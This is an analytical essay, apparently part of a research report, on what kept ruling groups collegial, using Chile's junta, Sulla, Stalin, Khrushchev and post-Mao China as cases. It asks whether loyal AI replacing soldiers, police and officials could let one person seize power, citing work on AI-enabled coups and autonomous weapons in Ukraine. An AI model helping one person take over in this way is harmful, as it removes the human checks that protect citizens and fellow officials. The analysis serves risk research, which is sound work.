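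In the late 1970s, Pinochet tried to combine executive and legislative power in his own hands, but the commanders of the navy and the air force resisted. Barros reads the constitution of 1980 as the compromise that ended this dispute. It left the junta's structure unchanged, but outsiders could not see what Pinochet had failed to get, so they took it for a way to prolong his rule. The constitution also required the plebiscite of October 1988, which he lost.

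The unanimity rule applied to legislation, and Pinochet increased his power in other ways. In 1974, the junta created a secret police, the DINA, under Colonel Manuel Contreras. By law it answered to the whole junta, but in practice Contreras reported to Pinochet. The DINA could watch, kidnap and kill without asking the navy or the air force for anything. The other junta members' veto over laws was little use against orders they never saw. The regime replaced the DINA with another agency in 1977, after DINA agents murdered Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, in Washington.

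Leigh's removal is harder to fit into Barros's account. He had quarreled with Pinochet for years and publicly called for a timetable for the return to civilian rule. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*, the junta's statute let its members serve until death, resignation or permanent disability. Leigh was in good health and refused to resign, but on July 24, 1978, the other three members declared him unable to continue, and General Fernando Matthei took his place. Most of the air force's generals left too, some because Matthei had been their junior and others in protest, but the air force did not fight.

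Neither his command of the air force nor the junta's rules protected Leigh once the other commanders had agreed to remove him. But Pinochet needed Merino and Mendoza to sign, so the expulsion was not a defection by Pinochet.

The air force also kept its place in the junta after Leigh left. Its pilots and mechanics would very likely have refused to work under an army general, so the new commander had to come from the air force. That commander, Matthei, did not become subservient to Pinochet. On the night of the plebiscite, he told reporters that Pinochet had lost, before the government admitted it. The next evening, as Barros recounts in *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*, Pinochet appeared on television in uniform and did not claim that he had won, but insisted that the vote had decided only who would lead the country.

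Of the four cases, Chile supports the first premise best, but it is hard to tell whether Pinochet was restrained by his need for the other services or by the threat they posed. The army was much larger and would probably have beaten them, but a war would have been ruinous even for the winner. He also needed sailors and airmen who took orders only from their own officers. If aircraft had flown themselves and responded to whoever held the right codes, he could have given Leigh's job to anyone he liked.

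Comparisons across many countries fit this picture fairly well. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, argue that colleagues can unseat a leader most easily in military regimes, less easily in single-party regimes and least easily where the ruler picks his own circle. In Argentina in 1981, for example, members of the junta overthrew its leader, Roberto Viola, because they disliked his talks with union leaders. But Frantz and Ezrow argue that officers have this advantage both because they control troops and because they belong to an organization that helps them act together, so one cannot tell from the ranking alone how much of the restraint comes from the troops.

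Barros also objects to scholars who use Chile as evidence that personalist regimes last longer than military ones. If he is right, researchers who trust the usual account will record more than sixteen years of collegial rule as one-person rule.

### Sulla's officers and his soldiers

The Roman Republic designed its highest office to prevent one-person rule. Two consuls shared the office for a year, and each could block the other. Armies belonged to the state, which decided who commanded them.

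In 88 BC, the consul Sulla was about to lead an army against Mithridates, a king in Asia Minor, when a politician named Sulpicius had the popular assembly transfer the command to Marius, who had been consul six times. Marius had a great reputation and a following in the city, and the Senate had authority, but neither had an army at hand. The other consul, Quintus Pompeius, was Sulla's ally. Sulla had six legions near Nola, about 35,000 men according to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*.

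According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, Sulla told his soldiers how Marius and Sulpicius had treated him but did not dare to mention marching on Rome. The soldiers proposed it themselves, because they expected plenty of plunder in Asia and feared that Marius would take other men there. Sulla marched even though all but one of his senior officers left him, unwilling to lead an army against their own country. Plutarch's *Life of Sulla* also describes the army as eager to go, while Sulla still hesitated.

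Sulla put one legion at each of two gates and a third at a bridge, left a fourth outside the walls, and entered the city with the rest. Marius and Sulpicius met him with men they had armed in a hurry. When the fight turned against them, they offered freedom to any slave who would join them, but nobody came, and they fled.

Almost all of Sulla's officers refused his order to march on Rome, but the soldiers could manage without them for a few days. This is a poor precedent for the hope that conscientious people in the middle of a chain of command will stop a takeover. Still, Sulla did not act against all his peers. His fellow consul, Quintus Pompeius, joined the march and praised what he was doing. Sulla also needed soldiers who were willing to go, whereas machines that obeyed their commander would not have to be promised plunder.

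Appian thinks that Sulla could perhaps have taken supreme power in 88 BC, but instead he sent the army away to Capua and went back to being consul. His colleagues did not force him to step back. He may have done so partly because he still wanted to fight Mithridates and could not hold Rome at the same time. He became dictator only several years later, after a civil war.

The death of the consul Quintus Pompeius shows how little a formal command had come to mean. The people, worried for his safety, gave him an army then under the general Gnaeus Pompeius. Gnaeus received him politely and stood aside. Soon afterwards, a crowd gathered around Quintus as if to listen to him and killed him. Gnaeus expressed outrage and took back his command. According to an ancient summary of Livy's history, he had arranged the murder. When the news reached Rome, Sulla kept friends around him day and night and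 before long left for his own army. In Appian's account, he later told envoys from the Senate that his devoted army could protect them better than they could protect him.

Before 88 BC, the legions obeyed whomever the state appointed, so Rome's leading men did not need private armies and were fairly safe from one another. Once the soldiers followed a particular general, his colleagues needed him but could not threaten him, and they could not enforce their votes.

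### How Stalin replaced his rivals' followers

When Stalin became the Communist Party's general secretary in 1922, his office assigned officials to posts, but he had no army. Trotsky headed the Red Army. Grigory Zinoviev led the party in Petrograd (later Leningrad), and Lev Kamenev led it in Moscow. Nikolai Bukharin edited the party newspaper, and Mikhail Tomsky ran the trade unions.

Regional party secretaries who owed their posts to Stalin's office had a large say in who went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, and the committee chose the Politburo. Stalin could therefore gain votes in Moscow through appointments in the provinces.

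Stalin and his allies took his rivals' followings away one at a time. In 1924, they put new men in charge of the army's political department and made Mikhail Frunze Trotsky's deputy. Trotsky gave up his command in January 1925, and Frunze succeeded him. Nikolai Uglanov took over the Moscow party organization, and when Kamenev turned against Stalin at the congress of December 1925, the Moscow delegates did not follow him. Zinoviev still had the Leningrad delegates, but almost no others. The opposition lost the main vote by 559 to 65, and within weeks Sergei Kirov was taking over the Leningrad organization. At the end of the decade, Tomsky lost the unions in much the same way.

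Stalin still needed people to run Leningrad, but he stopped needing Zinoviev once he could replace Zinoviev's followers with his own. Without an organization, Zinoviev also had little left to threaten him with. This is the closest precedent for replacing followers with machines, because the work continued under people loyal to Stalin.

Human replacements can acquire followers and opinions of their own, so a ruler who relies on them may never finish replacing them. Uglanov, who had helped defeat Kamenev, sided with Bukharin in 1928, and Stalin had to replace him in turn. By Khrushchev's later count, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Most had risen under Stalin, and he evidently did not trust them. A ruler whose AI systems reliably stayed loyal would not have this problem.

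Stalin also needed his colleagues while he was weakening them. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped him against Trotsky, and Bukharin helped him against Zinoviev and Kamenev. If his colleagues had combined against him early on, they could probably have removed him. Appointments do not explain all of his majorities, since many delegates preferred his policies. Walter Ulbricht tried the same method in East Germany, using purges and expulsions, but Frantz and Ezrow note that other members of his party limited what he gained.

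Stalin tried again in October 1952, when he announced a new Presidium of 25 people, many of them young. His old colleagues did not know how he had chosen them. Historians agree, according to Torigian, that he meant to get rid of the older leaders. Five months later, while Stalin was still alive, those leaders formed a smaller Presidium and restored their own positions. The younger men, who had depended on Stalin alone, lost their places.

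### Winters on oligarchs who keep their weapons

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters comes close to arguing that ruling groups last less well when their members are heavily armed. If members' own forces keep a ruling group collegial, we would expect the reverse. Winters defines oligarchs as people with enormous personal wealth, and he sorts oligarchies into four types by how they defend it. According to *Billionaires Oligarchy within*, a critical review in La Vie des idées, the types differ in whether the oligarchs can use violence themselves and whether rule is collective or personal and fragmented.

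| Type | Who has the weapons | Who rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch | Each oligarch, in his own domain | Medieval Europe |
| Ruling | The oligarchs, often partly disarmed | The oligarchs together | The Roman Republic, the Mafia's Commission |
| Sultanistic | One oligarch | That oligarch | Indonesia under Suharto, the Philippines under Marcos |
| Civil | An impersonal state | Officeholders, who do not rule as oligarchs | The United States, Singapore |

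Collegial rule most resembles what Winters calls a ruling oligarchy. In the chapter *Ruling Oligarchies*, he explains that wealthy people have often had more to fear from one another than from the poor. When each has his own fighters, each must worry that a neighbor will attack, and joint institutions do not remove that worry. Oligarchs cooperate successfully when they change how they supply force, for instance by hiring it together. *Sultanistic Oligarchies* (2012), the next chapter of the book, states that collective rule needs at least partial disarmament to be stable.

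The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* (2020) describes agreements among armed oligarchs, such as the Commission through which American Mafia bosses tried to settle their disputes, as very unstable. It attributes the longer survival of the Greek and Roman senates and the noble families of medieval Italian cities largely to their members taking less direct part in violence. Rome fits this pattern best. In Winters's account, as reported by La Vie des idées, the Republic carefully regulated force in the city and control of the armies, and it broke down when generals such as Caesar "gained personal and private command" of many legions. Sulla's march on Rome was an early case.

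The evidence for the general pattern is thinner. La Vie des idées finds Winters unconvincing on Athens and points out that he offers no theory of when one type of oligarchy becomes another. Disarmament may make groups stable, but groups whose members already trust one another may also be readier to disarm. An argument about wealthy people also may not apply to generals and party leaders. Beria was not an oligarch in Winters's sense, but his colleagues' fear of a man with private troops and a file on each of them is very close to the fear Winters describes.

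Disarmament carries its own danger, as the table shows. Members who give up their private forces may come under a shared force, but they may instead come under a colleague who kept his. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one man protects the others, who are unarmed or outgunned, for as long as he chooses. *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011), another review, notes that both Rome and the Philippines passed from collective to one-person rule. In *Oligarchy and Democracy*, an essay for The American Interest, Winters describes the better outcome, in which oligarchs disarmed in exchange for property rights that the modern state enforced through impersonal laws. This protects their wealth but removes them from government as a group, so it doesn't keep a ruling coalition collegial.

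### Which dependence did the restraining

In these cases, needing a particular colleague restrained people very little. Beria's colleagues arrested him despite his achievements, Sulla marched without his officers, and Stalin found other people to run Leningrad. Need clearly mattered only in Chile, where Pinochet needed the air force as an organization more than he needed Leigh.

The threat of force did more to stop one member from dominating the others. Beria's colleagues survived because they could find armed men to send against him, and Chile's separate services made it dangerous for any commander to try to rule alone. Yet the threat rarely came from a member's personal followers. The soldiers who arrested Beria belonged to the state, and so did the legions that had kept Rome's leading men safe from one another. Private forces mostly increased the danger, as Winters would expect, but their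 absence was not enough to keep members safe. Rome's leaders had no private armies in 88 BC, and they were helpless once the state's army obeyed Sulla.

The first premise therefore needs rewording. These groups stayed collegial while no member could count on enough armed people to overpower the rest, whether or not the other members commanded any themselves. Four cases picked for their differences cannot show that this was the main reason in most ruling groups, but they suggest that AI could replace every member's personal guard without much harm to collegial rule. The harm would come from a common force that obeyed one member and that the others could not persuade to turn against that member, whereas Malenkov and Khrushchev were able to persuade Moskalenko to arrest Beria.

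Even the reworded premise does not explain what happened to Trotsky. He still led the Red Army when his colleagues began to isolate him, and he never tried to use it against them.

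## Ideology, norms and party institutions as what held ruling groups together

Trotsky may have held back from an open fight with Stalin because he thought it would endanger the revolution. Levitsky and Way (2022) point out in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that he despised Stalin and was widely seen as Lenin's natural successor, yet still pledged loyalty to Stalin's group after it had excluded him. Western powers seemed to threaten the Soviet state, and he and the other dissidents feared creating a rival party.

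Explanations like this one are relevant to the argument's fifth premise, that only mutual dependence would hold a ruling group together. A shared cause, a party career or a rule about who decides might restrain the group's members even if they had no soldiers to fear.

### Shared struggle

Levitsky and Way count 20 regimes since 1900 that grew out of social revolutions, in which a movement from below violently overthrew the old regime, the state collapsed, and the new rulers set out to transform society. Such rulers usually provoke powerful enemies early on, for instance by seizing property or exporting their revolution. Civil or foreign wars followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. The regimes that survive these wars tend to have few organized rivals, an army and police that the revolutionaries built themselves, and leaders who believe they will survive or fall together. The leaders still compete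 and disagree about policy, but they almost never attack the regime, because their comrades would regard that as treason when the regime is under threat.

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, using all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. About 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19% of other autocracies. Their advantage in durability remained after controlling for wealth, growth, oil and regime type. Even among regimes with a ruling party, those with revolutionary origins were less than half as likely to collapse in a given year.

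*Beyond Patronage* (Levitsky and Way, 2012) compares four African ruling parties that all faced an economic crisis, foreign pressure and a strong opposition after 1990. The parties in Kenya and Zambia had little except patronage to hold them together, and they broke apart and eventually lost power. Patronage can keep politicians loyal in normal times, but it gives them little reason to stay with a party that is about to lose. One Zambian who left the ruling party in 1991 compared those who stayed to a fly that follows a corpse into the grave. The parties in Mozambique and Zimbabwe had a shared history of fighting their way into government, and they stayed intact.

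Levitsky and Way define a cohesive elite as one whose senior members rarely go over to the opposition, even if they cannot restrain their leader. They even take the purges under Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot as signs of cohesion, because the remaining officials closed ranks or kept silent. Trotsky's loyalty kept him from splitting the party and also from stopping Stalin. Shared belief can thus undermine collegial rule by making it easier for one member to remove the others, if they think that resisting him would help the enemy.

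Levitsky and Way note that Cuba, Vietnam, Mozambique and Nicaragua had no purges. But Fidel Castro governed Cuba without a party until 1965, and the party he then created held no congress for another ten years. Vietnam, whose leadership had no defections throughout the war against the United States, is a more promising example of belief holding a group together. The survival figures do not show how many other cases resemble Vietnam, because they count a regime as a survivor whether one person or ten people run it.

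The effects of belief and force are also hard to separate in these regimes. In Cuba and Vietnam, largely the same people led the party and the army, so members shared a cause with comrades who also commanded troops. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), a review of Levitsky and Way's book of that name, notes that some revolutionary regimes, including Rwanda and Eritrea, have lasted without a cohesive elite. It also notes that only six of the twenty regimes developed all the strengths the book's theory describes, and five of those six were unquestionably communist. Most communist regimes in Eastern Europe, the review adds, developed the same strengths without a revolution of their own, which suggests that how communist parties were organized explains part of the result.

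### A career worth waiting for

Ruling parties may keep ambitious people loyal by giving them something to wait for. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, starts from the problem that a dictator has no reason to reward an ally who builds no following of his own, because that ally cannot overthrow him. The ally can foresee this, which gives him a reason to start plotting. Paying off an ally who is already strong doesn't work either, because he can take the money and rebel anyway.

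In Magaloni's solution, the dictator lets a party decide who gets which office. Suppose, for illustration, that ruling the country is worth 10 a year and that everyone values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so ruling indefinitely is worth 100. A rival who rebels has a 30% chance of winning and loses 10 whether or not he wins, so rebellion is worth 20 to him. If he stays loyal, he gets nothing this year, but from next year on he has an even chance each year of holding an office worth 4 at first and 3% more each year after. Loyalty is therefore worth about 25 to him, which is more than rebellion, so he stays loyal.

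If the offices did not improve with time, loyalty would be worth only 18, and he would rebel. He would also rebel if he expected the dictator to ignore half of the party's nominations, because loyalty would then be worth about 12. The party therefore has to actually control promotions, and its members have to expect it to last.

Mexico is Magaloni's best example. In 1929, President Plutarco Elías Calles persuaded other revolutionary warlords to join a common party by ruling out his own reelection. The party then replaced the president every six years for nearly seven decades. A powerful man who lost the nomination could wait for the next one, which was safer than attempting an assassination. The warlords had armies when they made the deal, but it kept working long after the warlords were gone, which is close to what the fifth premise denies.

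The same pattern appears in broader data. Between 1950 and 2000, half of military regimes ended within 5 years, and fewer than 10% lasted more than 10. Among single-party regimes, 95% lasted more than 10 years and about half lasted 30. This is a problem for the view that rulers stay together because their colleagues are armed, since generals have more soldiers than party secretaries do. But these figures, too, measure only how long regimes last.

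Other research casts doubt on the party explanation. Furusawa (2025), in *Strong leader, fragile party*, cites a reanalysis of an earlier study in which the advantage of party regimes was no longer statistically significant once Mexico and the Soviet Union were excluded. He also shows that most authoritarian ruling parties revolve mainly or entirely around one leader. Yet he thinks even a weak party can help its members a little. Those on the committee that chooses parliamentary candidates can bring in their friends and build a following, which makes the leader more careful with them. By his account, such a party in 1990s Georgia prolonged Eduard Shevardnadze's rule.

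Magaloni's mechanism also depends on the threat of rebellion, which it seems to replace. The dictator honors the party's promises of promotion because his colleagues would plot against him if he broke too many. If AI cut a rebellion's chance of success in the illustration from 30% to 5%, rebelling would not be worth the risk, and the rival would stay quiet even if he expected no office at all. The dictator could then fill the posts as he liked. He might still want the services for which the party rewards its members, such as turning out voters, spying on citizens and preventing riots, but AI might perform these too.

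Where dictators allow multiparty elections, senior politicians can threaten to leave the ruling party and take their voters with them, which requires no soldiers. Magaloni argues that this threat strengthens a party against its leader, even if the opposition never comes close to winning. The threat works only as long as the leader cannot easily cancel or rig the election.

### Tanzania, Guinea and the Greek oligarchs

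Rules can also restrain a ruler by giving other people power of their own. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Anne Meng compares Tanzania and Guinea, which looked much alike after independence. Both had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. When Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded the party and abolished the constitution. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, retired the following year, and his party is still in power after four peaceful successions.

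Meng attributes the difference to who else held power at the top. Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and to make the vice president the successor if a president died. Its presidents kept the main cabinet posts filled and seldom changed the vice president. Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defense minister for more than half his time in office, and his defense ministers lasted less than three years on average. His constitution had no term limit and no clear rule of succession.

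Meng asks why a dictator who created a written rule could not simply abolish it. Her answer is that a vice president or defense minister who stays in office for years acquires staff, money and supporters, and becomes the obvious person to rally around if the president breaks the rules. The ruler has then given someone else the means to challenge him. Parties and legislatures do not do this by themselves. Autocracies had a ruling party 87% of the time between 1946 and 2008 and a constitution 93% of the time, yet 44% of their changes of leader were not peaceful.

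This only partly competes with the first premise, because Meng's rules work by making the leader depend on people who can now threaten him. They would fail in a state where AI ran the ministries and took orders from the president, since a defense minister would then have a title and an office but no control over armed force. Tanzania is also better evidence of orderly succession than of collegial rule, since Nyerere stayed in office until 1985 and picked his own successor.

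Greek oligarchs of the fifth and fourth centuries BC depended on equality among themselves. The historian Matthew Simonton argues in *Classical Greek Oligarchy* (2017) that they designed institutions to keep the peace within their own ranks and to stop the common people from organizing. These included power-sharing among members, targeted repression and rewards for informers. An oligarch who felt cheated could appeal to the people against his colleagues, which might bring down the whole group. In the *Politics*, Aristotle gives such rivalry as a cause of revolution and remarks that an oligarchy at peace with itself is not easily destroyed from within.

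In Simonton's account, oligarchs valued rules of equality partly because they faced a large and hostile population. The rules therefore had a practical purpose, but they also depended on that threat. Oligarchs who could reliably suppress the population with machines would have less to fear from quarrels among themselves, and the member who controlled the machines would have little reason to keep treating the others as equals.

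### How Khrushchev survived June 1957

Joseph Torigian doubts that party rules decided much even in the regimes where they should have been strongest. In *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, he argues that the winners after Stalin and Mao relied on their personal standing and on damaging information about their rivals. They also exploited uncertainty about which body had the right to decide, and they competed for control of the army and the political police, which did not automatically obey orders from above. Political scientists often describe communist leadership contests instead as a kind of market, he explains in The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022), in which contenders offer policies or patronage to a defined group and the most popular offer wins.

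The Soviet crisis of June 1957 is a good test, because the formal rules seemed to favor the side that lost. On June 18, Khrushchev's opponents surprised him with a meeting of the Presidium while some of his allies were away. Seven of its eleven full members, including Premier Bulganin, Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich, wanted to remove him as first secretary of the party. According to Brown's *'She Saved Him'* (2025), Mikoyan was the only ally present who had a vote. The plotters had also arranged for the defense minister, Zhukov, to be on army duties 65 kilometers away.

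Khrushchev and Mikoyan stalled by objecting that some Presidium members were absent. Zhukov arrived late and helped force a postponement of the vote. Khrushchev's supporters alerted members of the Central Committee, the larger body that formally elected the Presidium, who demanded that the committee decide the question. Zhukov sent military aircraft to collect other members from the provinces. The committee met from June 22 to 29, backed Khrushchev and condemned his opponents.

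Nobody took official minutes between June 18 and 21, and the participants' accounts conflict. Mikoyan claimed in his memoirs that he had saved Khrushchev, but Khrushchev thought Mikoyan had been passive. Zhukov remembered Khrushchev telling him that only he, Zhukov, could have saved the situation. Brown gives much of the credit to Ekaterina Furtseva, a party secretary and nonvoting member of the Presidium whom most histories of the crisis leave out. CIA analysts concluded in 1962 that she had contacted committee members in Moscow and summoned the provincial party bosses.

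These events are hard to explain if nobody cared about party rules. Khrushchev's opponents had the premiership and a majority, but they did not arrest him, and they let a larger body overrule them. Zhukov used his aircraft to bring in voters when he could perhaps have brought in paratroopers, so Khrushchev evidently valued a vote more than a show of force. The losers were sent far from Moscow but were not killed, whereas Beria's colleagues had him shot in 1953.

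Torigian can reply that the rules left open the crucial question of whether the Presidium or the Central Committee had the last word. Each side favored the body in which it had a majority. The defense minister had no vote in the Presidium, yet he refused to acknowledge its decision, and nobody could make him. Khrushchev had also worked to secure his majority in the committee. Siegelbaum, in *The Anti-Party Group*, describes how Khrushchev used his power of appointment to build a network of loyal clients in the central and regional party organizations, much as Stalin had done.

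The committee also debated policy less than one might expect. Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. He read out a doomed marshal's plea for his life and the insults the two men had written on it, and people in the hall shouted "Butchers!" The crimes were real, but the historian Matthew Lenoe points out that all the rivals for Stalin's succession were implicated in his mass violence and had been hunting for material against one another, or making it up. Whoever chose which files to read from could therefore decide who looked guilty.

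On balance, the rules seem to have shaped how Khrushchev won and what happened to the losers, while appointments and the army did more to decide that he would win. Torigian grants the rules some influence. He writes that Politburo members do not shoot at each other during meetings, and he calls their contests a "knife fight with weird rules". If Zhukov had joined the other side, the provincial members might have reached Moscow only after the matter was settled. An AI system that ran the party's travel, telephones and archives would give whoever controlled it much of the same influence over who got to vote and what they heard beforehand.

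Personal prestige does not belong clearly to either side. In August 1977, at a celebration of the founding of China's army, a giant portrait of Deng Xiaoping appeared on the backdrop and the whole crowd stood and applauded. Deng had been back at work for less than a month, and Hua Guofeng was still the country's leader. The party leadership declared the applause a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked the declaration. The officers remembered Deng from the civil war and thought Hua had no business giving them orders. Deng's rank had little to do with their reaction. Such prestige gives a leader power over armed people, but it exists only in their minds, so he would lose that power if machines replaced them.

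### China after Mao

After Mao's death, China's leaders had strong reasons to prefer collective leadership, since many had suffered under his one-man rule. Researchers disagree about how far they achieved it. Torigian thinks Deng had no interest in sharing power, and he quotes the party elder Li Rui, who called Deng "half a Mao Zedong". Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert, whose research The World summarizes, think a power-sharing arrangement lasted more than three decades. The two views can be partly reconciled if collegial rule was strongest after Deng, under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao.

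Leber and his coauthors attribute the arrangement to an old guard of retired leaders and party elders. The elders had helped the next generation of officials rise, and many of those officials remained loyal to them. A new leader who tried to take everything for himself could expect the elders to organize resistance if they trusted one another enough to act together. By 2012, the elders' age had weakened this check on Xi Jinping, and Hu was too unpopular to strengthen it after he retired.

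The formal rules changed later, in March 2018, when the National People's Congress removed the two-term limit on the presidency from the constitution. The presidency is a largely ceremonial post, and the more powerful positions of party leader and chairman of the Central Military Commission had never had a formal limit. The amendment mattered mostly because it let Xi keep all three posts, and because nobody stopped it. Meng, writing about the twentieth century, gives China as an example of a highly institutionalized dictatorship with a constitution that stands above the leader. The amendment fits her general theory better than it fits her example, because the limit was removed after the people who might have defended it had lost their power.

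Xi has since removed most of the army's leadership. In October 2025, China's defense ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the military commission. In January 2026, it announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. By then, of the seven members who took office in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who oversaw military discipline, had not been removed or put under investigation.

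The official reasons for the generals' fall are corruption and breaches of discipline, and outsiders cannot tell how true these charges are. Commanding troops did not protect them, just as commanding the police did not protect Beria. Their fall also shows that Xi still needs generals and cannot be sure of them, since he has to keep replacing them, including ones he promoted himself.

China counts against the idea that party institutions are enough to keep leaders collegial, because the party kept its ideology, committees and congresses while collective leadership disappeared. It is weaker evidence against the claim that norms mattered. Party elders had networks of loyal officials, but they also remembered Mao's rule best and most feared its return. When they died or retired, the group lost both a check on its leader and some of its belief in sharing power.

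### Which bonds AI could weaken

These bonds differ in how much they depend on people whom AI might replace.

| What holds the group together | What it depends on | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a common cause | The members' own convictions | Hardly at all, at least directly |
| Habits of consultation and equality | Members who expect them and object to breaches | Little, unless objecting becomes pointless |
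| A common enemy | An enemy who could exploit a split | By making the regime safe from that enemy |
| The prospect of future office | Posts to fill and a party that fills them | By reducing the posts or the risk of breaking promises |
| Party discipline | Officials, informers and files | By doing the officials' and informers' work for one member |
| High offices with real power | A ministry's staff and money | By making the ministry answer to the leader |
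| Prestige among soldiers | Soldiers who remember and admire | By replacing the soldiers |

Belief and habit are the bonds least exposed to AI, since a ruler cannot automate his colleagues' convictions or his own. The historical evidence on them is also the hardest to interpret. Shared belief kept revolutionary regimes in power but often failed to protect the leaders from one another. The party institutions with the best record, such as Mexico's, are much more exposed because they need large numbers of people whose careers depend on the party, and a leader who has reason to fear disappointing them.

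The material and normative explanations predict the same behavior when the members are about equally strong and also believe in sharing power. The predictions differ once one member can easily and almost certainly overpower the rest but the group's beliefs and rules have not changed. If he still consults his colleagues and lets them outvote him on matters he cares about, especially how long he stays in office, something other than their strength is restraining him. If he stops within a few years, their strength was probably what restrained him.

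Some historical cases come close to separating the effect of shared beliefs from that of the balance of power, but none does so fully. Trotsky may have been unsure that the Red Army would follow him against the party. Zhukov did not use the army when Khrushchev dismissed him a few months after the June 1957 crisis, but he too may have doubted that it would obey. In China, the balance of power and the group's beliefs changed together. Private records can help because they show whether members arguing behind closed doors appealed to a rule or to the forces backing them. The minutes of Chile's junta are valuable for this reason, but unfortunately there are none for the Presidium's meetings of June 18 to 21, 1957.

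A ruling group in which one member gained sole control of the surveillance and security systems would come closer to a clean test. Observers could see whether he still consulted the others on decisions he could make alone.

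## Which of a ruler's human supporters AI could replace

No government could run that test today, because surveillance and weapons still take many people to operate. The argument's second premise is that AI could eventually do their work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar defend this idea in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They argue that even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to pay for both. Because these people can refuse, they each hold some power. AI that could do their work and obeyed one person would remove this limit on the ruler. Strikes would fail because machines would take over the strikers' jobs. The ruler would no longer need even the allies who had helped him seize power, because AI could replace them too.

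The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson and his coauthors wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond existing systems, though many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years. They expect such AI to be plentiful. If a copy needed no more computation than a human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might cut to less than $1.

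Copies of an AI model might solve a ruler's loyalty problem for good, which human replacements never did. Stalin, for example, had to replace men he had promoted himself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and go on replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI systems that remain under control do not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. A ruler's colleagues have often relied on people who do such things, such as Moskalenko, who was willing to arrest Beria.

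*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a slower route that requires no plot. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the administration, which has given them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. They would adopt AI to save money and keep up with rival states, and each step would leave them needing people a little less. Something similar could happen inside a ruling group. A defense minister might approve a series of sensible budgets for AI and gradually lose his hold over his colleagues as a result.

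The paper compares such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes. The comparison also suggests a limit, because rulers with oil money can ignore many of their citizens but still spend some of it to keep social elites and the army loyal. A ruler can stop needing taxpayers and still need soldiers, so it makes sense to consider each group of supporters separately.

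### Soldiers

Soldiers supply force, but they also decide whether to use it. One marshal refused to arrest Beria, and nearly all of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on Rome. Tom Davidson argues in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that an American president attempting a coup would get little help from the armed forces, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too.

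In Ukraine, machines have taken over some of the most dangerous fighting. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three aerial drones and two ground robots, all armed with machine guns, killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya. The Ukrainians did not need to send troops to attack the position. But people controlled the machines remotely and could have refused to fire.

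Most of the more than 7,000 ground robot missions that Ukraine's defense ministry counted in January 2026 delivered supplies and ammunition or evacuated the wounded, according to *Fedorov* (2026), a report by the Slovenian news site 24ur. Even when robots alone carry out an assault, soldiers have to occupy and secure the ground afterwards, as The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* points out. This is a serious limitation for a takeover, since plotters usually want to hold buildings and people rather than destroy them.

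Weapons that choose their own targets would remove the operator as well. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe writes that drones with any autonomous functions seem to be a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. Many of these drones guide themselves only through the last part of the flight, after a person has picked the target. Russia's V2U drone can apparently select and attack a target without help once someone has launched it. Some V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 carried no external equipment for communicating with an operator. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), published in November, describes autonomous weapons as not yet widely used, though analysts report that Russia has deployed them in Ukraine and the United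 States in Iran.

A drone like the V2U would be of little use to a general who wanted to arrest two colleagues. He would need machines that could search a ministry, tell his colleagues' guards from his own and take prisoners alive. But he might not need many, since a minority of an army can win if the rest stand aside. So even if most of the army were still human, soldiers might not be able to prevent a takeover by refusing to join it.

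People can also keep their posts but have less chance to refuse. AI now helps choose targets, and in this year's war with Iran the United States struck as many as 1,000 a day. If 50 people checked that many targets in a ten-hour shift, each person would have half an hour per target. Five people would have three minutes per target and would probably approve nearly everything. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher quoted by Gulf News, asks how to ensure that such operators use their own judgment rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations.

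### Police and informers

Police refusals are often quiet. An officer ignores what he sees, or an informer leaves a name out of his report. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a security service can bring down a government by letting others do it. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, the East German police and army let about 70,000 demonstrators march through the city. Nine days later, Erich Honecker resigned as party leader because his colleagues in the Politburo had turned against him.

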